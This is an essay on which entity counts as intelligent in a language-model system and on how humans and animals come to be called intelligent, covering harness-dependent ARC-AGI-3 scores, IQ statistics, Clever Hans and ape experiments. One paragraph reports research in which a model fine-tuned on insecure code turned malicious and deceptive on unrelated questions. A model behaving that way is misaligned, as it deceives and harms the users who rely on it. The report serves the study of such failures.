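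A conversation is a better candidate for intelligence than the bare weights. If a user points out a mistake in the third reply, the fourth may correct it and the fifth may avoid it. Ryle counted correcting slips and learning from examples among the marks of intelligence, so "intelligent" could well be true of a conversation. However, anything learned is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it.

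### The character

People who talk to a chatbot often feel that they are talking to somebody in particular, a patient and helpful assistant with a name. Murray Shanahan has proposed that we understand this as role play, an idea Beckmann and Butlin trace to a 2022 essay by Janus and a 2023 paper by Shanahan and colleagues. A network trained on a vast range of human writing can continue a text in the voice of a physician, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. The helpful assistant is another such role. A chatbot's apology is what the assistant in such a dialogue would say, and we shouldn't infer from it that anything feels regret.

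Congdon uses this account to argue against Chalmers. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. Congdon doubts that we can learn much about the model's psychology from states that a single instruction can reverse.

The objection that a chatbot is only playing a role counts more against saying that it is sorry than against saying that it is intelligent. An actor can play a surgeon without knowing how to operate, but an actor who plays a chess champion by beating strong opponents in real games can play chess. Similarly, a correct proof is still correct if the model wrote it in character. A character can also be less able than the model behind it. A model that can add may get its sums wrong when asked to play a child who can't. The ability to add therefore belongs to the running model, and the character affects how much of it we see.

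Shanahan's account may also make the characters sound more fleeting than they are. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. The number of dimensions that accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles was 4 in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles typical of an assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, as if the training had changed its character and not just how it wrote code. A control model trained on secure code gave no such answers.

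Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which a model had drifted from the assistant into a mystical character. They edited the stored results from the model's earlier replies to push them towards the assistant, without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a "language model" all ten times after it. They describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from a single model, but it suggests that a conversation keeps its character partly through these stored results.

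They conclude that a character could be a bearer either as the part of one conversation in which it is active or as the machinery inside the model that produces it wherever it appears. If the character is the machinery, the same assistant takes part in a huge number of conversations at once.

It is less clear whether changing the character changes the model's knowledge. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which a model convincingly played a historical figure such as Darwin but largely kept its internal distinction between true and false claims. That fits the view that the ability belongs to the model and not to the role. Lampinen and colleagues, however, found that the distinction depended on the character. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a role such as Darwin is superficial, whereas the assistant and the malicious character are deeper. If so, some changes of character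 might affect how well a system reasons, and we would have to specify which character we were calling intelligent.

Keeling and Street argue that a character arises in the conversation, as the user and the model each anticipate what the other will do, and not inside the model. They compare this to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which two friends play a queen and a bard. The queen and the bard have no minds, because the players' minds already explain everything that happens. With a chatbot, Keeling and Street claim, we can't predict the conversation efficiently without attributing beliefs and desires to the character, and on one theory of the mind this is enough for the character to have them. If they are right, the character could be intelligent, but the user would deserve some of the credit, since the same model may produce a more impressive character with a physicist who asks searching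 questions than with a bored teenager.

### The product, and two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Most people use a language model only through a product that adds instructions, keeps track of the conversation and may save information for later or give the model access to tools. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* distinguishes the model from the system around it. A product can also outlast its models. Someone who says that ChatGPT has become more intelligent over the years may be right about the product, even though the company has replaced one set of weights with another and no finished set has improved.

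A test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the surrounding software can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model the board, carries out its moves and determines how much of the past it can see.

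ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward notes that the model writes for itself, and anything left out of them may be lost. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, which is called compaction. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

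OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already explained why such features help. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that these features help.

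Neither of Astra's scores measures the weights alone, because weights can't play a game until a program runs them and passes on their moves. The 62.7% measures the weights working from a notebook, rather like Birch's doctors with their patient's notes. The 99.9% measures one continuing conversation with much more of its history intact, which is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. The news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even with its reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. In these games, then, keeping track of what had already happened helped more than reasoning harder about the next move.

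A person who forgot her train of thought after every move would play badly too, and we would blame her memory rather than her reasoning. The Standard harness could still be fair. ARC Prize uses it to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The other score is more relevant to what a product can do.

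ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third set-up, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The people who took the test had no such help, so ARC Prize treats these results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

The more work a model's harness (the software around it) does, the more of the credit may belong to the people who wrote the harness. If it already contained the rules of the games in a test, a good score would show how clever its programmers were. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge about its format.

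A later result shows how large the effect of a harness may be. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's model of that name an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents says its open-source harness reached 99.95% with the same model and completed every level, though this is a developer's claim about its own software. The company also says the difference shows "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness", which assumes that the intelligence was in the model all along. One could equally say that the model and harness together are more intelligent than the model with a simpler harness, and we can't tell from the scores which description is better.

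The choice of harness can also distort comparisons between models. TNW admits that it was among those that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two harnesses. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores for Astra and noted that OpenAI's announcement had highlighted the higher one.

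### Whether intelligence needs a point of view

The philosopher Tim Crane doubts that any of these candidates has a mind. In the interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), he accepts Arnold's summary of his argument. A thing with a mind must have a point of view, perhaps with a single consciousness. But hundreds of thousands of people may be using the same model at once, and it gives them incompatible answers. If one person gave all those answers, we would think she had suffered some kind of breakdown. So the model has no single point of view, and therefore no mind.

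The argument works well against the weights and against a computer that serves many users, but less well against a conversation. Each conversation has its own history, and what one user types normally doesn't affect the replies to another. Conversations might share weights without sharing a point of view, as identical twins share genes. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which a character can have one self at work and another at home in the same body. If that makes sense, a single physical system can support more than one point of view. Crane could reply that a conversation isn't conscious and so has no point of view either, but that reply doesn't depend on the number of users and needs a separate argument about consciousness.

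Drexler would object to Crane's argument differently, because he doesn't think intelligence needs a single subject. AI systems solve mathematical problems, design proteins and write text. They can pass tasks to one another, and companies can run copies of them on thousands of machines. Drexler calls all this intelligence, but he sees it as a pool of resources rather than an intelligent being. In his view, the question of which entity is intelligent comes from mistakenly thinking of machines as people.

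Crane thinks "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "rational", which we apply to the way somebody performs a cognitive task. Taken alone, this might help Drexler, because we could then call a proof intelligent without first deciding who or what produced it. But Crane also distinguishes thinking from intelligent thinking. If a language model has no mind and can't think, there is no thinking to evaluate, however good the proof is. His position is consistent, but it depends on the claim that only something with a point of view can think.

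That claim is harder to defend for solving problems than for feeling pain. Pain has to be somebody's pain, but a research team can produce an intelligent plan without sharing one consciousness. Crane could answer that each member of the team is conscious, which is not obviously true of anything in Drexler's pool. But he would still have to explain why the members' points of view make the plan intelligent, when we usually judge a plan by how well it deals with the problem. Most of the researchers Højer and colleagues surveyed didn't count consciousness as relevant to intelligence, so they don't seem to share his requirement.

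## Why humans are assumed to be intelligent

Nearly everyone who answered the survey by Højer and colleagues called human adults intelligent, although nobody had tested the adults or said which part of a person the word describes. People can give several reasons for taking human intelligence for granted. We learn the word "intelligent" from human examples. Each of us knows that we think, and supposes that other people do too. Human achievements would be hard to explain if nobody were intelligent. Finally, intelligence tests seem to measure something in people. This last reason gives the weakest support, although it looks the most scientific.

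### The prototypical intelligent person

In "The Concept of Intelligence" (1979), the psychologist Ulric Neisser explained how examples could fix the meaning of the word "intelligence". He relied on research into everyday categories such as birds and furniture. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin does. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis proposed in *Family Resemblances* (1975) that things seem typical of a category to the extent that they share attributes with its other members, even if few or no attributes are common to every member.

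Neisser argued that we call people intelligent to the extent that they resemble a prototype, an imagined person with all the typical features of intelligence. Suppose the prototype has ten features, and that Anna has the first six and Ben has the last six. Both resemble the prototype equally, but they have only two features in common. Neisser concluded that calling someone intelligent describes only their resemblance to the prototype, and that there is no such quality as intelligence, just as there is no quality of "chairness" that makes something a chair.

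If he is right, asking whether a language model is intelligent means asking how closely it resembles an intelligent person, and no further fact about the network's internals would settle the question. His view would also explain why humans so readily count as intelligent. Every feature of the prototype is a human feature, so almost any person resembles it more than a crow or a stone does. The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, calls our concept of intelligence "anthropo-limited" for a similar reason: we notice intelligence in an octopus partly because it opens jars, as we do.

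But Neisser was explaining why we call some people intelligent and others not. An ordinary person may match the prototype poorly, in which case his account gives us no reason to call that person intelligent. To conclude that humans in general are intelligent, we have to add that even people who match the prototype poorly match it closely enough, and the prototype alone doesn't tell us how close a match must be.

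People also have different prototypes of intelligence. In *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers*, Buckley, Hyland and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier survey in which experts and laypeople listed the characteristics of intelligence and others rated how important each one was. Both groups included verbal ability and problem-solving, but the experts' third component was practical intelligence and the laypeople's was social competence. Buckley and colleagues used the same method with engineering students in Ireland and Sweden, whose idea of an intelligent engineer included conscientiousness and drive. Reasoning emerged as a separate component only when the researchers pooled the two countries' answers. A language model might come close to the experts' prototype but be hard to compare with the students', because it is unclear what drive would be in such a system.

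Another objection to prototype theories is that people can have a concept while being wrong about what it applies to. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) takes this objection from the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence. Someone whose idea of a clever person is a man who knows Latin can still wonder whether a farmer who has never been to school is clever, and can discover that she is. He couldn't discover this if "clever" meant only "like my prototype".

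### Intelligence and the standard metre

"Humans are intelligent" may resemble "The standard metre is one metre long". Until 1960, the definition of the metre depended on a metal bar kept near Paris. In section 50 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that we can say neither that this bar is a metre long nor that it isn't. He meant that we use the bar to measure other things, so measuring it against itself would tell us nothing. He was not attributing a mysterious property to it.

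Saul Kripke disagreed in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures he gave in 1970. He imagined somebody who introduces the word "metre" for the length of a certain stick at a certain time. This person knows, without measuring, that the stick is a metre long at that time. But "The stick is a metre long" could have been false, because somebody might have heated the stick beforehand and made it expand.

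If humans set the standard for intelligence as the stick does for the metre, Wittgenstein's remark implies that calling humans intelligent does not report a discovery. On Kripke's view, it is true that humans are intelligent, and we know this without investigation, but they might have evolved with no more intelligence than sponges. On either view, we could not discover that humans, as they actually are, lack intelligence.

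When we call people intelligent, we assume that their own abilities explain what they do. This assumption could be false, however unlikely that is. Suppose we learned that everybody we had ever met was a puppet, and that engineers on another planet worked out each word and movement and sent it by radio. We would probably conclude that the engineers were intelligent and the puppets were not. The comparison between people and the metre bar fails here, because no discovery about the inside of the bar could have shown that it wasn't a metre long.

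The comparison also fails because pointing to a person and saying "that is intelligence" doesn't specify which property is meant, as pointing to a stick and saying "that length" does. The person also speaks, feels pain, breathes and has a childhood. Pointing to more people doesn't help much, since nearly all of them share these traits.

Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Anyone with good enough instruments can now measure the metal bar that once defined it, and may find the bar slightly too long or too short. Similarly, if scientists adopted a definition of intelligence that didn't mention humans, "Humans are intelligent" would become a claim that could be tested.

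### The paradigm-case argument

In the 1920s the physicist Arthur Eddington wrote that a floorboard isn't solid, because the atoms in it are mostly empty space. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied that we learn what "solid" means from things like floorboards, so if a floorboard isn't solid, the word has lost its meaning. Philosophers later called this reasoning the paradigm-case argument, and used it in the 1940s and 1950s against people who doubted that anybody had knowledge or free will.

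Applied to intelligence, the argument is that we teach children the word "intelligent" with examples, such as a girl who works out how to open a puzzle box or a mechanic who finds the fault in an engine. Being intelligent means being like these examples in the relevant way, so the girl and the mechanic must be intelligent, and anyone who denies it is using the word in a different sense.

The main objection is that people can teach a word with examples it doesn't fit. In the seventeenth century, villagers might have taught their children the word "witch" by pointing to certain women. But the word also expressed a false theory, that witches do harm by magic. Nobody can do that, so none of those women was a witch. A word is therefore guaranteed to fit the examples used to teach it only if its meaning includes no further condition that they could fail to meet.

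"Intelligent" has such a further meaning if it means something like being able to learn, understand and solve problems. People plainly meet that condition, as anyone can see by watching the girl open the box. The argument therefore adds little to what we can already observe, though it makes it hard to deny that humans are intelligent without using the word in a different sense.

The argument from usual examples is much weaker for "generally intelligent". In the *Nature* article discussed on Daily Nous, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and say that we can recognise such cases without exact boundaries. But "general" already has its own meaning, which concerns how many kinds of things somebody can do. Humans could be the usual example of general intelligence and still turn out to be specialised, just as the women called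 witches could be the usual examples of witches without being witches.

### Arguing from one's own case

John Stuart Mill gave a classic argument for believing in other minds in 1865. I know that injuries cause me pain and that the pain makes me cry out. I see other people get injured and cry out, but I can't observe whether they feel pain in between. Since their bodies are like mine, I infer that they do. One could argue the same way about intelligence. I solve an equation by thinking, so when my neighbour solves it, she was probably thinking too.

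This argument generalises from a single case to billions of people, which is a well-known problem. Wittgenstein thought it irresponsible to generalise about pain in this way. The argument is also less useful for intelligence than for pain, because looking inward may tell me that I am thinking but not whether I am thinking well. Someone who feels sure that he has found a flaw in Einstein's theory is usually wrong, and he can find out by having his calculations checked. Buckley and colleagues cite research in which women tend to judge themselves more harshly than men do, so self-assessment isn't a reliable guide even to one's own abilities.

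Children don't appear to learn the word this way either. A child may hear that her sister is clever, and see why, long before she wonders about her own intelligence. One's own case is still some evidence of how other people think, because human brains are very similar. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, starts from this similarity. But shared biology only makes it likely that other people think roughly as I do, and whether any of us is intelligent depends on what we can do by thinking.

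### What human achievements show

Humans have built cathedrals, worked out the orbits of planets and developed vaccines. They could hardly have done these things without learning, planning and solving problems. Luck would not explain so many successes. Instinct would not explain them either, since people in one century routinely do things nobody in the previous century knew how to do.

This is better evidence than the other reasons provide, because it could have come out differently. If humans had never learned anything new, or had failed whenever their surroundings changed, we would have reason to think they weren't intelligent. The evidence also concerns abilities rather than species membership.

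Great achievements are misleading about individuals, however, because many people produced them over several generations, with the help of books, tools and institutions. Nobody could build a jet engine alone from raw materials, and most people who use calculus couldn't have invented it. Smaller accomplishments are better evidence that an ordinary person is intelligent. She learned a language as a child, can find another way home when a road is closed, and can organise a surprise party without the guest of honour finding out.

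"People solve problems because they are intelligent" is a poor explanation if being intelligent only means being able to solve problems. It is a better one if we can name the abilities involved, such as remembering several steps at once or noticing that a new problem resembles an old one. Then we can ask whether something else has those abilities, and whether they explain what it does.

### Why IQ does not measure the species

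Modern intelligence tests go back to the French psychologist Alfred Binet. Francis Galton and James McKeen Cattell looked for intelligence in simple tasks, such as telling two sensations apart, but Binet had more success with complex ones (McNemar, 1964). By 1925, many group tests were on the market. McNemar also joked that intelligent people need no definition of intelligence because they know it is what "the other guy lacks". This is close to the truth about IQ, which measures how people differ.

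To calculate an IQ, a psychologist first gives the test to a large sample of people, usually of the same age as the person she wants to assess. This is the norm group. If its average number of correct answers is μ, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores are spread) of σ, then a person with r correct answers has

z = (r − μ) / σ

IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose the norm group averages 40 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone with 52 correct answers is 1.5 standard deviations above the average (z = 1.5), so her IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.5 = 122.5. The average z in the norm group is zero, so the average IQ is 100.

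Now suppose everyone becomes able to answer twice as many questions. The average rises to 80 correct answers, the standard deviation rises to 16, and the same woman answers 104 correctly. Her z is (104 − 80) / 16, which is still 1.5, so her IQ is still 122.5. The average IQ is also still 100. It would be 100 even for a species that could barely count, provided psychologists wrote a test easy enough to separate its better performers from its worse ones.

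During the twentieth century, people in many countries improved on intelligence tests by the equivalent of about three IQ points per decade, and test publishers kept resetting the average to 100. Psychologists can still compare generations by scoring grandchildren against their grandparents' norm group, but this only compares one group of people with another.

A person's answers on an IQ test are some evidence about human abilities in general. She has to understand the instructions to get any answers right, and completing a pattern she has never seen before takes some reasoning. Converting the answers to an IQ removes this evidence, so it is better to treat the answers themselves as small achievements, like finding another way home.

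The same limitation applies to g, the "general factor" of intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others too. Marks in classics had a correlation of 0.83 with marks in French and 0.63 even with marks in music, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. He proposed that a single factor, g, contributes to every test, along with something specific to that test:

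x<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>g + e<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is a person's score on test i, λ<sub>i</sub> is the weight of g in that test, and e<sub>i</sub> is the part of the score specific to that test. If the scores and g are standardized, and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights. For example, tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 should have a correlation of 0.48.

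Later researchers have repeatedly found positive correlations of this kind in very different sets of tests. But correlations depend on differences between people. If everyone had the same level of g, it could not produce any correlation between tests, and a statistician would find no general factor, even if everyone were brilliant. So a strong general factor shows that some people tend to do better than others across tests, but not how much any of them can do. The same would be true of a general factor in the scores of language models.

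The pattern also doesn't prove that the brain contains a single thing called general intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, independent abilities would produce the same pattern if each test drew on a large number of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares g to horsepower, which is a real and useful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves.

### Whether human intelligence is general

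Pinker accepts g but thinks that "general intelligence", in the sense of something people hope to build into a machine, is meaningless. When GPT-3 was one of the most powerful language models, he complained that people described general intelligence either circularly, as being "smarter than humans in every way", or as an almost magical power to solve any problem.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network researcher Yann LeCun, call the generality of human intelligence an illusion. They think people define generality by what humans can do and then credit humans with having it. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking over rough ground and recognising objects. We hardly notice how difficult these tasks are, or how many others we can't do, such as finding our way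 by echoes as bats do.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. Because an ordinary computer program can beat him easily, they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and that humans in general are bad at it. This is a fair point about chess, but it doesn't follow that Carlsen isn't intelligent, or that his intelligence isn't general. They themselves say that humans have an incredible ability to adapt within the range of tasks for which they evolved.

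Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

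A machine with ten switches and one lamp helps to explain this disagreement. The switches have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible settings, and a rule determines whether the lamp is on for each setting. There are 2<sup>1,024</sup> such rules, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, so nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. But given any one rule, a person with a notebook could write down whether the lamp is on for all 1,024 settings and use the rule perfectly, which supports Hassabis and Musk. With a hundred switches, the list would have about 10<sup>30</sup> lines. If the rule had no pattern to make it shorter, nobody could write it down, and Goldfeder and colleagues would be right about what people can do in practice.

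No computer could meet their standard either, because none could write down that list. If being general means coping with every possible problem, nothing made of finite matter is general, and the word is useless for comparing anything. In ordinary English, "general" seldom means "unlimited". A general hospital treats many kinds of illness but doesn't treat animals. So François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, does not contradict himself when he says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, though Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms.

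Many definitions of intelligence are circular. Chen and his colleagues begin with a common one, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. If "a human" means humanity as a whole, humans pass by definition, just as the metre bar was a metre long by definition. If it means one person, almost nobody passes, because passing would require doing nearly all the mental work that lawyers, mathematicians, poets and air traffic controllers do between them. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, finds it odd that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by human abilities and then call it an anthropocentric bias to demand a human ability such as controlling a body.

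The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the same site, thinks the important step in their case for machine intelligence is an assumption. They write that they assume, as they think Alan Turing would have done, that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have made this assumption. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, one that can do whatever any other computer can do if it has the right program. Easwaran says it isn't clear that Turing would have applied this idea to intelligence, a word that appears only once in his 1950 paper after the title.

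The assumption matters because their argument compares language models with people. They say that we credit people with general intelligence because of what people do and say, and that the best language models now do as much or more. If people don't have general intelligence, matching them doesn't show that a language model has it. Dropping the assumption also makes it harder to criticise language models, because a critic who objects that a model can't do everything is describing a limitation that people share.

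One can avoid much of this by saying that humans can do and learn more kinds of things than crows or chess programs can, which is true whether or not anybody should be called "general" without qualification. Goldfeder and colleagues do not dispute that humans are intelligent, only how far their intelligence extends.

### Phillis Wheatley and the people left out

People have often applied the claim that humans are intelligent to only some human beings. Phillis Wheatley arrived in Boston on a slave ship in 1761, aged about seven or eight. The family that bought her taught her to read, and a newspaper published one of her poems when she was thirteen or fourteen. In 1772 a ship's captain tried to sell a book of her poems in London. *Our Phillis, Ourselves* (Brooks, 2010) quotes a letter in which a Boston merchant reported that the captain had failed because people did not believe that "a Negro"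 had written them. When the book came out in 1773, it included a statement in which eighteen prominent men of Boston declared that they believed Wheatley had written the poems, and that "some of the best Judges" had examined her.

According to a popular story, these eighteen men questioned her themselves. The literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. made the scene famous. In *Phillis Wheatley on Trial* (2003), he acknowledges that the details are lost and that he has often imagined what happened, but Gilestro tells the story as fact. Brooks points out that no record of such an examination is known and that the men never said they had conducted one. They signed on 28 October 1772, when Boston was holding an emergency meeting about who should pay the colony's judges. Brooks thinks that Wheatley or a helper collected the signatures around that meeting. The evidence is circumstantial, though the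 merchant did write that Wheatley "had a paper drawn up & signd". Her biographer Vincent Carretta also suspects that no formal examination took place, according to the National Constitution Center. Whether or not the men examined her, the letter shows that people doubted her authorship because she was black.

Some readers accepted the poems as evidence. Voltaire wrote that Wheatley had proved that black people could write poetry, and George Washington praised her "poetical talents". But Thomas Jefferson wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", and that the poems were beneath criticism. Gates explains that the statement by the eighteen men did not rebut Jefferson, because he was objecting that the poems were not real poetry, whoever had written them.

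Gilestro uses Jefferson as an example of what he calls the mimicry trap, in which someone who is already sure that a certain kind of being can't be intelligent sees it do something that would normally count as intelligent and calls it mere imitation. Gilestro thinks some critics of language models reason the same way. He adds that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing in the debate about language models is comparable to the wrongs done to enslaved Africans.

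His reading of Jefferson is plausible, but disliking Wheatley's poems is not enough to show prejudice. Several black critics in the twentieth century also called her an imitator, and they weren't denying that black people could write poetry. Better evidence is that Jefferson admitted Epictetus, Terence and Phaedrus had been slaves in ancient Rome, but explained their success by saying they were white. He was therefore judging Wheatley by her race as well as by her poems.

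The paradigm-case argument would not have helped Phillis Wheatley, because it supports applying a word to the examples from which people learn it, and Jefferson's examples of poets were white. Neisser's prototype would not have helped her either if the intelligent person Jefferson imagined was also white. Her writing counted in her favour, because readers could compare it with other poems. Jefferson learned the word "poet" from white examples, but this did not teach him that only white people could be poets. Similarly, learning "intelligent" from human examples does not teach a child that only humans can be intelligent.

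## Why the intelligence of animals is uncertain

Many people who take human intelligence for granted are unsure whether a crow, an octopus or an ant is intelligent. These animals have little in common, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. A caged ape that hides stones to throw at zoo visitors later may show that its species can plan. As The Hinternet's *The Problem with “Animal Intelligence”* points out, it doesn't show that animals in general can, since animals include corals as well as elephants.

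Two of the reasons for withholding a "yes" from language models apply even to a single animal species. First, people may not know what the animal is doing. A dog that opens a gate may understand the latch, or it may only have learned that pushing its head up in a certain spot lets it out. Second, the meaning of "intelligent" may not determine whether the word applies to the animal. Biologists can explain in detail how a desert ant finds its way home, yet people still disagree about whether the ant is intelligent.

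Someone who says "it's only instinct" may mean that the animal didn't work anything out, or that instinct doesn't count as intelligence however well it works. The first is a claim about the animal, and the second is about what the word "intelligence" covers.

### A dog at a gate and a horse that could count

The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier called Tony, who could let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Morgan had watched him from the start. Tony liked to put his head between the railings and look out at the road, and one day he happened to put it under the latch and the gate swung open. He then took about three weeks to learn to go straight to the right gap. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

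In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan proposed a rule that psychologists now call Morgan's canon. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Association, which links an action with its result, is lower than reasoning. Morgan didn't defend the canon as a preference for simple explanations, though people often do. He thought that the simplest explanation of a dog's clever behavior might well be that it reasons as we do, but that being simple didn't guarantee that an explanation was true. He later added that the canon allows us to explain an animal's action by reasoning if we have independent evidence that the animal can reason.

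A scientist who follows the canon and always prefers the lower explanation will rarely credit an animal with reasoning it lacks, but she may often overlook reasoning it has. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the second mistake "anthropodenial". He argued that when closely related species, such as humans and chimpanzees, act alike in the same situation, we should start by assuming they do so for the same reasons. Both rules offer only a starting assumption, which still has to be tested.

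The most famous such test involved Hans, a horse in Berlin. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, had taught Hans to answer questions by tapping his hoof, and Hans seemed able to add, read and tell the time. In 1904 a commission of experts found no sign of trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When shown a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if the questioner hadn't. Hans also failed when blinders kept him from seeing the questioner.

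Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly after asking Hans a question, to watch his hoof, and raised their heads a little when he reached the right number. Von Osten did this too, without knowing it. Pfungst then took the horse's place. He tapped with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers, and all but two gave him the same signals.

Pfungst's experiments showed that Hans couldn't do arithmetic but could detect tiny movements that a commission of experts had missed. People could accept these results and still disagree about whether to call that ability intelligent, and nothing in them would show who was right.

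### Trial and error, or insight

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch and bite at everything until it hit the loop or lever by accident. One cat needed 160 seconds to get out the first time, 30 the second and 90 the third, and only about 7 by the twenty-fourth. Thorndike reasoned that once a cat understood the loop, it would escape quickly every time. The gradual improvement suggested that success was strengthening a habit.

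Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War, objected that the cats couldn't see how the boxes worked, so they had nothing to understand. He gave his chimpanzees problems in which everything they needed was in view. In the best-known problem, a chimpanzee named Sultan had two hollow bamboo sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside the bars. Sultan failed for about an hour and gave up. Later, while playing with the sticks, he happened to hold them in line and pushed the thinner one into the thicker one. He at once ran to the bars and pulled in the banana.

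Köhler called this insight, meaning that Sultan saw that the joined sticks would reach. But Sultan had often pulled in fruit with a stick, so he may have joined the two by accident and then used them as he usually used a long stick. Watching him again would not show which explanation is right, because both predict what he did.

One way to separate insight from earlier learning is to control what the animal has learned before. In 1945 Herbert Birch gave six young chimpanzees a rake and put food out of reach, and four failed to get it. After three days with sticks to play with, all six solved the problem quickly. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the wall and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana hung too high and the box stood elsewhere, the pigeons looked from one to the other, then pushed the box under the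 banana and climbed up. Pigeons that had learned only some of these skills failed. A sudden solution after a pause, which had impressed Köhler, can therefore come from combining old habits. Whether to call this insight depends on how one defines the word.

Researchers can also change the problem so that habit and understanding lead to different actions. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli (1994) put a nut in a clear tube with a trap in the middle. A monkey could push the nut out with a stick, but if it pushed from the wrong end, the nut fell into the trap. One of four capuchin monkeys learned to choose the correct end. When the researchers turned the tube so that the trap was on top and couldn't catch anything, she still avoided it. She had apparently learned to push from the end farther from the nut without understanding why this worked. However, the old rule still got her the nut,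 so she had no reason to stop using it even if she did understand.

### Apes and children on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave a battery of 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and six were social, such as following somebody's gaze. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, spread over several days.

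The researchers compared two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, young children should be ahead by about the same amount on all the tasks. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, young children should be ahead mainly on the social tasks.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
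| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to a cup to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

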